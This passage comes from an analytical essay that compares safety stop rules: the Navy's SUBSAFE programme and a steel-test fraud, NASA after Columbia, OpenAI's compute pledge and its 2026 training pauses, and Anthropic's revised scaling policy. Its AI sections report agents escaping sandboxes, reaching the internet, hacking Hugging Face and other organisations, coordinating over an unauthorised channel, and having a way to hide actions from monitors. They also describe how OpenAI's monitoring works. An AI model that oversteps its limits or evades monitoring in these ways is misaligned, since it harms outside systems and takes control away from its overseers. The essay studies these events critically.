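NASA managers could defer an upgrade and keep flying, which saved money but left the crews to bear the risk. Under SUBSAFE, the Navy loses the use of a submarine whose overhaul is late. This protects the crew, but it did not lead the Navy to fix its shipyards quickly. In 2018 private shipyards told GAO that they had room for repair work for at least five years, and GAO found that the Navy had never fully weighed the cost of idle submarines against the cost of using private shipyards.

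Pressure could still affect the rule in less visible ways. The Navy routinely considers whether it can safely operate older submarines for longer than planned, and in 2025 it was seeking approval to extend the lives of two of them. Such an extension may be sound engineering, but a shortage of submarines could influence the technical judgement behind it.

### Why the Navy could afford the rule

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis might have justified sending *Boise* to sea. Assume that a year of operations is worth at least the $80 million the Navy pays for it. Losing the crew of about 135 would count as a loss of $1.9 billion, at the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million per death prevented, and replacing the submarine might add $3 billion. Keeping *Boise* in port is then worthwhile only if diving without a certificate would raise the annual chance of losing it by more than about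 1 in 60. Before SUBSAFE, the Navy lost one submarine every three years from its entire fleet, so the annual risk to each vessel was much lower than that.

The calculation has the same weakness as the one at Davis-Besse, because an analyst would have had to guess the condition of pipes and valves that were overdue for inspection.

The Navy is also unusually able to pay for safety and to hold back a submarine that doesn't meet its requirements. In 2018 it was spending over $9 billion a year on 51 attack submarines, or nearly $180 million each, and it wrote the SUBSAFE requirements into its contracts. It could keep *Boise* in port and send another submarine. An electricity company that shuts its only reactor has nothing to sell, and a refinery that pays for better equipment may have competitors that don't. The small fleet also makes it practical to keep a signed record of every certified part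 for decades.

Money was still sometimes short. Sullivan told Congress that the command responsible for SUBSAFE had hired over 1,000 engineers since 1998, but that departures had reduced the net gain to 300. He worried that compulsory staff cuts would soon leave too few people to support and check submarine work. A stop rule can catch a missed inspection, but not one done badly by a tired or inexperienced engineer.

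### Falsified steel tests

For about 30 years, much of the evidence from the Navy's leading supplier of high-strength steel castings for submarines was false. The supplier was a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, which the company Bradken bought in 2008. Shipbuilders used its castings in hulls, and the foundry had to test each batch to show that the steel would not fail in events such as a collision.

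Elaine Thomas, the foundry's director of metallurgy, changed the test results when batches of steel failed. According to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022), she did this for over 240 batches, about half of those the foundry made for the Navy, and the fraud lasted 32 years and affected 30 submarines. The fraud came to light in 2017, so it must have begun in about 1985, the year the Navy set up its independent safety office.

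A laboratory employee discovered the fraud in May 2017 after noticing altered test cards. Bradken told the Navy, but then misled it by suggesting that the discrepancies were not fraud, according to the Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020). Prosecutors found no evidence that the company's managers had known earlier. Thomas received 30 months in prison. The judge called it "a crime of pride and ego" by someone who thought she knew better than those who set the standards, and did not blame greed or a tight budget.

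SUBSAFE's requirement for signed evidence gave the Navy little protection against someone who signed false records. An auditor can confirm from a test form that somebody completed it, but has to retest the steel to know whether the results are true. The Navy could have paid for regular retests of a random sample of castings at another laboratory. Half the batches were affected, so even a few retests would probably have exposed the problem.

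None of the 30 submarines sank. The Navy's standards may have left enough margin for weaker steel, or the submarines may never have met conditions that required the full strength. Either way, the safety record stayed perfect while one of SUBSAFE's safeguards was partly missing, so the record does not prove that every part of the programme was working.

The Navy also did not apply its rule strictly. The rule that a part without valid evidence cannot be certified would, if read strictly, have kept all the affected submarines in port. Instead, the Navy spent nearly $14 million and 50,000 engineering hours assessing the parts and the risk, and it still monitors some of them. SUBSAFE allows its technical experts to accept exceptions, and doing so here may well have been reasonable. But the rule was much easier to apply to *Boise* than it would have been to 30 submarines at once.

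### What NASA took from the Navy

The Columbia board admired SUBSAFE mainly because it gave control of technical requirements to engineers who had no schedule to meet. NASA had let the Shuttle programme approve its own waivers. More than 3,000 were in force in 2003, and over a third had not been reviewed for ten years, according to the House Science Committee's *NASA's Response to the Columbia Report* (2003). The Shuttle's design rules did not allow any foam to hit its heat shield, but NASA had kept flying under a waiver.

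NASA had begun studying the Navy's methods in August 2002, before the accident. Forty Navy staff visited the Kennedy Space Center from 13 to 17 January 2003, the week *Columbia* took off on its last flight. After the accident, 45 senior NASA managers attended a Navy seminar on the decision to launch *Challenger*. By October 2003, NASA had signed an agreement with the Navy to share information about suppliers. They were completing two more agreements, which would let them take part in each other's audits and engineering investigations.

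NASA was slower to give anyone the power to refuse. It accepted the board's whole report, but in its first plan, in September 2003, it said little about the independent technical authority that the board wanted. In July it had opened a new safety centre in Virginia and described it as consistent with the board's advice, but it withdrew the claim when the board disagreed. According to SpaceNews, Congressman Nick Smith complained at a hearing the next month that NASA seemed to be planning a return to "business as usual".

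After *Challenger*, a team from the National Academy of Sciences could reject NASA's technical changes, and it turned down the first two designs for repairing the booster joint. The Academy offered a similar service in 2003, but NASA apparently declined. The outside group that NASA appointed instead could only give advice. Sean O'Keefe, who then ran NASA, feared that outside approval would make the agency's managers seem less responsible for safety. The Navy also makes the final decision itself, but it requires the agreement of engineers who can stop a submarine from going to sea.

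## OpenAI's safety pledges and the computing power given to them

The US Navy could send another submarine to sea while USS *Boise* sat in port, but an AI developer may have only one new flagship model in training, and every week of delay helps its rivals. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has repeatedly promised to put safety ahead of speed. In 2023 it pledged a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling superhuman AI, but ten months later people close to the work said it had not kept the pledge. In 2026 it paused training twice, each time after its AI systems had got out of the environments meant to contain them.

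### What is scarce at an AI developer

OpenAI has had little trouble raising money. By October 2025 it had committed about $1.4 trillion to infrastructure for roughly 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. But it spends far more than it earns, so it depends on investors who expect it to remain among the leading AI companies.

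Compute, the computing power used to train, run and study AI models, is hard to get. Data centres take years to build, and a chip being used to test a model for dangerous behaviour can't also be used to train the next model or serve paying customers. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, helps decide which ideas get compute and has had to rank 300 internal projects, according to Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has similar limits. The White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to one model, partly because it worried that the company lacked the compute to serve more customers as well as the government, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*.

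AI developers are also short of time. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and a company that falls two months behind just before such a sale may lose customers and get a lower price for its shares. A developer therefore gives up much more by taking chips or senior engineers away from its next model, or by holding that model back, than by giving $100 million to university safety researchers, which delays none of its important work.

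### A fifth of the compute

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, would lead it with Jan Leike, who ran OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI behave as its developers intend). They gave themselves four years. They planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a human, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work.

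OpenAI promised its alignment initiative "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) reported that Leike called this "not a small amount". The pledge went beyond stating a priority by reserving a share of resources. But the South China Morning Post left out "to date" when it described the pledge, and those words made a large difference because they limited it to computing power OpenAI had already secured.

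Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in 2023 and its total grew tenfold over the four years, at a steady rate.

| Year | Total compute | A fifth of the 2023 stock | Its share of the total | A fifth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20 |
| 2024 | 178 | 20 | 11% | 36 |
| 2025 | 316 | 20 | 6% | 63 |
| 2026 | 562 | 20 | 4% | 112 |
| 2027 | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 200 |

By 2027 OpenAI could keep its promise with 2% of its compute, though many readers probably thought it had offered 20%. The amount promised is also uncertain. OpenAI might have meant a fifth of the chips it had secured when it made the promise, running continuously for four years, or a fixed quantity of computing to use at any point in those years. It also expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted safety work elsewhere in the company toward the promise.

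Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded their team. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised compute. A person from the team told TechCrunch in May that OpenAI often refused requests for even a fraction of it. Leike wrote publicly that his group had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

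Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it. He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, followed with a longer defence of the company's approach to safety but did not say how much compute the team had received.

Most of these sources were anonymous, and OpenAI could in principle have planned to provide most of the compute later, since the four years had barely begun. But Leike made the complaint under his own name, and such a plan is hard to believe given that OpenAI disbanded the team. OpenAI could have settled the matter by publishing how much compute it had in July 2023 and how much the team had used. Without those figures, outsiders could not tell whether it was keeping the pledge, which also set no yearly targets.

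### The clause about rivals

OpenAI's safety framework, called the Preparedness Framework, sorts dangerous abilities, such as hacking, into "High" and "Critical" levels. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that allows it to lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities in that area without comparable safeguards.

To use the clause, OpenAI must confirm that the rival has done this, announce the change publicly, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

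There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. If criminals can already get dangerous help from one company's model, a second company prevents less harm by refusing them but still loses customers. The weak point is the judgement about overall risk. Suppose a rival's careless release raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack from 1% to 5%, and dropping one of OpenAI's safeguards would add another 0.2 percentage points. That would have been a 20% increase before the rival's release, but it is only a 4% increase afterwards. The expected harm from dropping the safeguard is the same in both cases, yet it seems easier to accept when the existing risk is higher.

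The argument also works only for misuse by customers. If OpenAI loses control of its own systems, a rival's carelessness doesn't reduce the damage. The clause also requires OpenAI to be only slightly more careful than the rival, so the least careful developer of a powerful model can influence how low OpenAI's standards may fall. These requirements are not a true safety floor, because they can fall when competition makes them expensive.

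Altman took a firmer line in September 2026, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023. Removing the clause would be a simple way for OpenAI to put Altman's words into its rules.

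### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. The models were acting as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own by running code and using software tools. They found a way onto the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) summarises an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to which about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 took part in the attack.

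OpenAI said that an internal research model had mainly driven the incident, and that the models' actions did not match the goals of their assigned tasks. The incident is better documented than any other event at OpenAI that year. The company published a technical report and had the security firm CrowdStrike help check its account, while METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, assessed the models' behaviour.

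### The August pause

OpenAI described its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the attack, it had stopped running advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then checked each type of work before allowing it to resume. For two weeks it also halted reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer.

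On 7 August, internal tests of an unreleased model called Astra gave OpenAI another reason besides the attack. The results were so strong that the company could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability, meaning that the model could find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems on its own. Astra had played no part in the July attack. OpenAI restricted it because of a test result, before it was known to have harmed anyone, but tightened its general security only after an accident.

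OpenAI said the new security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the compute used just to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Idle chips could have cost much more. Altman has set a target of $20 billion per gigawatt of capacity. If that equipment lasts five years, two weeks of disuse would waste about $150 million. OpenAI presumably gave many of the chips other work, so the delay may have mattered more than the money.

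Outsiders could not check the pause. OpenAI would not say when the slowdown had begun or when it would end, according to *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, a summary of Guardian reporting by the Russian news site The Insider. OpenAI's head of safety said things were still very far from normal. Ten days after the announcement, the company restarted its largest run, as it later explained in its September post *Path to Astra*. It then began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra, the first it had rated a Critical cybersecurity risk, according to Fortune (2026).

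Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause but said a developer should take as long as it needs to meet a safety standard, rather than stop for a fixed period. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought the effort looked genuine but said whether it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify. Anthropic argued that its safeguards made such a pause unnecessary. OpenAI was also losing people it needed for the work, including its head of ethics and several senior alignment researchers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

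### Another 20%

OpenAI also began to use much more compute to monitor its models. Its monitoring had concentrated on models that employees used internally and on its most advanced reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work, but the July attack began in an evaluation. NASA made a similar mistake when it ranked Shuttle upgrades without recognising foam as a danger.

Under the new system, small detectors examine a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These check the model's actions and written reasoning for signs of theft, sabotage or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools when the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

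If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. Staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Like the Navy's dive certificate, this rule makes stopping the default. It only helps if the monitors detect the problem, and Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, has acknowledged that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives.

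OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes extra compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored" (inference means running a model). The 2023 pledge was also 20%, but the match is a coincidence. If the monitored work uses half of OpenAI's compute, monitoring takes another 10% of the total, and if it uses a tenth, monitoring takes 2%. A spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers, but The Next Web reports that the company did not say what share of its compute it was monitoring.

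The money and chips also have a different purpose. The 2023 pledge was meant to fund research on an unsolved problem, while the monitoring system guards models that OpenAI is already training and using. The company needs both, but monitoring has a better chance of surviving a shortage of compute because OpenAI has made it a condition of running its most capable models. Spending on it therefore rises automatically as OpenAI does more of that work. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment research to the new secure environments first, while much other work was still waiting.

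### The September pause and a shelved model

On about 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and again paused training of its most capable models. It restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Both of the year's training pauses had ended by December, but OpenAI kept the tighter limits on internet access.

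The September pause also followed an incident, but a much smaller one than in July, when the agents had entered another company's systems. This time limited internet access was enough for OpenAI to stop, which suggests it had become quicker to give up training time.

During those 11 days, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents escaped from sandboxes (the closed environments meant to hold them), moved between systems and reached the live internet. They used previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings. OpenAI said it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. Still, its research environment had several ways out a month after it restarted its largest training run in August. Some of the flaws would have been hard to find in advance, but the August pause was too short to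 find even the mistakes in the settings.

Outsiders could check part of this work. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

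At the end of September OpenAI also abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. Exame, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the model had done worse in safety tests. Reuters, citing the same report, says the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The decision came shortly before OpenAI's annual developer conference, when a new model would have attracted the most attention.

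Of all OpenAI's decisions in 2026, this may be the best evidence that its safety commitments affect what it does. The company had a finished model, rivals and an announcement date, and it stopped because of a test rather than an attack by the model. But the account comes from press reports, and outsiders would need the test results to judge how dangerous the model was. The model may also have been a poor product, since customers don't want an agent that ignores their instructions, so OpenAI may have given up less than it seemed to.

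OpenAI said in September that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Forgoing the sale of shares may have been a larger sacrifice. The company also promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which would let them see a pause from inside the company.

### A limit without a number

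On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki asked developers to agree on a common limit to how capable their models may become, and not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

He would base the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gives the token that actually comes next a probability *p*, and the text has *N* tokens, then:

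Log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*

A lower figure means better predictions. The exponential of the negative of the figure is the probability that the model typically assigned to the right token. The table shows this probability for Pachocki's figures, assuming he used natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
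| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki argues that even small differences in this number matter, because new abilities have appeared as it fell and nobody knew beforehand which ones would come. He doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70 either. A developer can measure perplexity on every model, but if it waits for a test of a particular danger, it may not have one ready when the danger arrives. He worries that by 2027 AI could improve pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, faster than it improves monitoring.

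Perplexity also has an advantage over a limit on compute, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this argument in a personal capacity, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

However, perplexity misses many gains in capability. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the newer model was far more capable. OpenAI had made most of its progress by teaching models to reason at length, which does not lower their perplexity. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and wants to combine perplexity with other measurements.

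Comparing companies is also difficult. Suppose a model's errors on a document add up to 900. The log-perplexity is 0.90 if the developer's software splits the document into 1,000 tokens, but 1.00 if it splits it into 900 longer tokens, even though the model has predicted the document equally well in both cases. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's head of AI objected that laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, and that Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score does not prove accuracy. Scoring models per character instead of per token, on a common set of test documents, would remove some of the difficulty.

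Nobody outside OpenAI can reproduce Pachocki's figures, because he measured them on the company's private code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was partly due to how Pachocki measured it. Publishing the figures also lets rivals see more clearly how OpenAI's models are progressing. Pachocki said he had considered this before deciding that shared safety measures mattered more.

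The proposal came after both pauses, but it concerns models that OpenAI had not yet announced. It is structured as a stop rule, with one condition for stopping and another for starting again. However, Pachocki set no first limit and no date, so the rule cannot yet stop anything. His proposal is more cautious than the British government's 1989 promise of train protection, because developers would agree on the terms before committing themselves, but they have a reason to delay agreement while they are racing one another. Pachocki's chart included a GPT-6.2 and an internal model with an even better score, so OpenAI was still improving its models while it waited.

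Altman and Brockman broadened the argument on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, writing that wanting to keep people in control was a reason both to build AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman adding that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and people's own abilities grow. Landymore also mocks him for warning about a technology his own company is racing to build.

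The mockery is a little unfair after a year in which OpenAI stopped training twice. But a principle like this does not constrain a company until someone sets a specific threshold, and without one, outsiders cannot verify compliance. Hours earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced that his company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks.

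## Anthropic's pause commitment and its 2026 delays

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, hoping to show that a company could build powerful AI carefully and still make money. In 2023 it promised to pause training more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew the promise in February 2026 but still delayed its own training later that year. On 30 November its CEO, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks. Eleven days earlier, Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its initial share sale, which KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* describes as the largest on record.

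### The promise of 2023

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The policy was meant to prevent catastrophes that would not have happened without an AI model, such as thousands of deaths. If a model could do certain dangerous things, the policy required Anthropic to adopt a stricter set of protections, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 applied to models that could not reliably help anyone make a biological weapon, and ASL-3 to models that could significantly help a person with basic technical knowledge make one.

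Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* singled out the company's commitment to pause training or delay releases "whenever our scaling capability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". Two years later, the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the commitment in different words, promising not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk "below acceptable levels". In a footnote, Anthropic made an exception to this stop rule, saying it might lower the required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. OpenAI has a similar clause about rivals.

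The rule was also weak because Anthropic had not written the safeguards for the higher levels, so nobody could tell whether it was meeting them. In 2023 Anthropic said it would write the ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3. It introduced ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, but in February 2026 it still described the higher levels as "largely undefined".

Anthropic could also change the rule at any time. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) records what it calls a minor revision on 14 May 2025, the month it first put ASL-3 into effect. Until then, the ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders, which made the standard easier to meet. Navy engineers can also grant exceptions to the submarine safety rules, but Anthropic both set the standard and had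 to meet the deadline.

The policy did delay one release, briefly but at a very inconvenient time for the business. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says that in February 2025 safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. The model was about to go on sale, rivals were launching their own, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests, a decision he said had been painful. After nearly a week, the tests showed that the model was less capable than the staff had feared, and Anthropic released it.

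### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out what Anthropic would do in three situations, which depend on its competitors. The last row of the table covers a situation the appendix leaves out.

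| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every rival with such a model, or close to one, has strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
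| A rival is close behind and has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

A "highly capable" model is one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because of AI tools. This suggests that Anthropic was getting close to the threshold, although the estimate uses a different starting point and more chips or staff could explain some of the increase. But leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so the last row was the most likely to apply.

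Even when Anthropic is ahead, it promises to delay only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A long delay would eliminate the lead and so end the obligation.

Anthropic added other commitments in return. It would publish a risk report on its models every three to six months, and a "roadmap" of safety goals on which it would grade itself. The chief executive and a designated officer would normally approve each risk report and any resulting plans. If a decision to go ahead relied heavily on the argument that other companies' models were dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board, would also have to approve the report. This check is useful because any company in a race will find that argument tempting.

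Later revisions softened the change without reversing it. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated July 2026, states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy does not require it. But Anthropic had also narrowed promised access to the complete risk reports, from all staff with ordinary clearance in February to at least 200 employees in July, with a lightly edited version for the rest. It had about 5,300 employees by the end of September.

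### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds were ambiguous in practice. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not enough to conclude that the risk was high. It supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but stronger models were available before such studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly and were giving priority to growth and competition. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the higher safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

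The third reason is awkward because the 2023 promise already covered this problem: Anthropic was supposed to stop if it could not build the required safeguard. Anthropic replied that stopping while others continued could make the world less safe, since the least careful developers would then set the pace of AI development.

An invented example shows what this reply depends on. Suppose only the leading developer's model can cause a catastrophe. Anthropic leads with a model that carries a 2% risk, and a pause would cut that to 1%. A rival that overtook it during the pause would bring a 5% risk. If *q* is the chance of being overtaken, then:

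Risk after a pause = (1 − *q*) × 1% + *q* × 5%

Pausing lowers the risk only if *q* is below 25%, so a company with a narrow lead should not pause. But if the rival's model also carried a 2% risk, pausing would help unless Anthropic was certain to be overtaken. Anthropic's case therefore depends on its being much safer than its rivals, which every developer can believe about itself. The newsletter Memorandum makes a similar objection, calling Anthropic's logic coherent but the same as what participants in every arms race have said.

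Other critics pointed to Anthropic's finances. itbb noted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* that Anthropic dropped the commitment in the same month that it raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* put the company's value at around $4 billion when it made the promise. The timing does not show that investors asked for the change. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it no longer made sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". But competition and investment are hard to separate, because a company that falls behind also finds it harder to raise money.

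Anthropic described the danger of pausing while careless rivals pressed ahead, but admitted that this had "not yet arisen". It dropped its pause commitment before having to pause for long, so nobody knows whether it would have complied.

### The summer incidents and the first essay

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic said that its models had hacked three organisations during security tests, which it discovered by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company then paused training of unreleased models in its riskier environments for several weeks. Anthropic disclosed the pause only at the end of August. When OpenAI announced its own pause earlier that month, Anthropic had argued that its safeguards made one unnecessary.

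Anthropic lost research time by pausing, but it did so in response to an accident. Delays to its Mythos models are weaker evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 and another model, Fable 5, for several weeks earlier that summer to comply with American export controls, so that delay shows little about the company's own priorities.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved in a way that would be far more dangerous in a stronger model. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

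Amodei also explained why he had seen little point in pausing in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so researchers could have learned little about those problems by studying them. By 2026, developers could use a delay to study such behaviour directly, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His argument is better than a general plea for caution because he gave a specific use for the time. It would also justify some delay by a single company.

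Anthropic promised to carry out only one part of the plan on its own, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The slowdown would need agreement first between companies and then between governments. Later that month, Anthropic released a new model, Opus 5.5.

### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October, Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus a company must file before selling shares to the American public. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages described risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned that its models did a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a model with the wrong goals could undermine the work meant to catch it.

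Anthropic also treated safety as a business cost. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*, the company warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. It had already delayed pretraining of a new base model by more than a month to protect its technology and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) from theft.

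Reuters had seen an earlier draft. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic did not disclose how much it spent on safety research and told investors the returns were unclear. It acknowledged that safety research competed with model development for computing power, money and skilled people. It also said it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive.

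The same article gives rare figures on how Anthropic divided its compute. Anthropic said that in a sample week in July, safety work used 6% of its compute for AI research and development, and 12% of the part used by AI systems doing research. OpenAI's 2023 pledge was a share of a different total, so the figures are not directly comparable. A single week chosen by the company is weak evidence, though OpenAI published less than this about its pledge.

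Mowshowitz read the whole filing and concluded that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. In his view, the company played down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He also found that its main business plan was to have its models help build their successors, and that it expected to lose to rivals if this failed. In his September essay, Amodei had said developers should pursue that process "very carefully, if at all". Investors were therefore buying shares in a company whose growth depended on work its chief executive wanted to slow down. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic believes that the work is dangerous and that stopping alone would ruin the company.

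### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and announced the new delay on 30 November, alongside Amodei's second essay. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the decision. NASA, BP and OpenAI all made some of their largest changes after accidents, so a delay without one would be stronger evidence that Anthropic's commitment affects its decisions.

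Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and it was now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. Although 100 people are only about 2% of its workforce, the first group came mainly from the teams that train and run models, whose staff Anthropic can least easily spare. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

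Anthropic also imposed a 14-day wait before a newly trained model may help research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The wait slows research little when new models are infrequent. If one arrives every 90 days, researchers go without its help for about 16% of the time, but this rises to about 47% if one arrives every 30 days. If each generation needs help from the one before, there can be at most 26 generations in a year, however fast the models work. The rule therefore becomes stricter as the danger it addresses grows. Like the Navy's rule on diving certificates, it applies by default. The wait is still short, and it is useful only if staff test the model during those two weeks and can extend the wait if they find a problem.

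### What the delay cost

Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Amodei estimates that 6 to 12 months generally separate American from Chinese models, and six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that gap.

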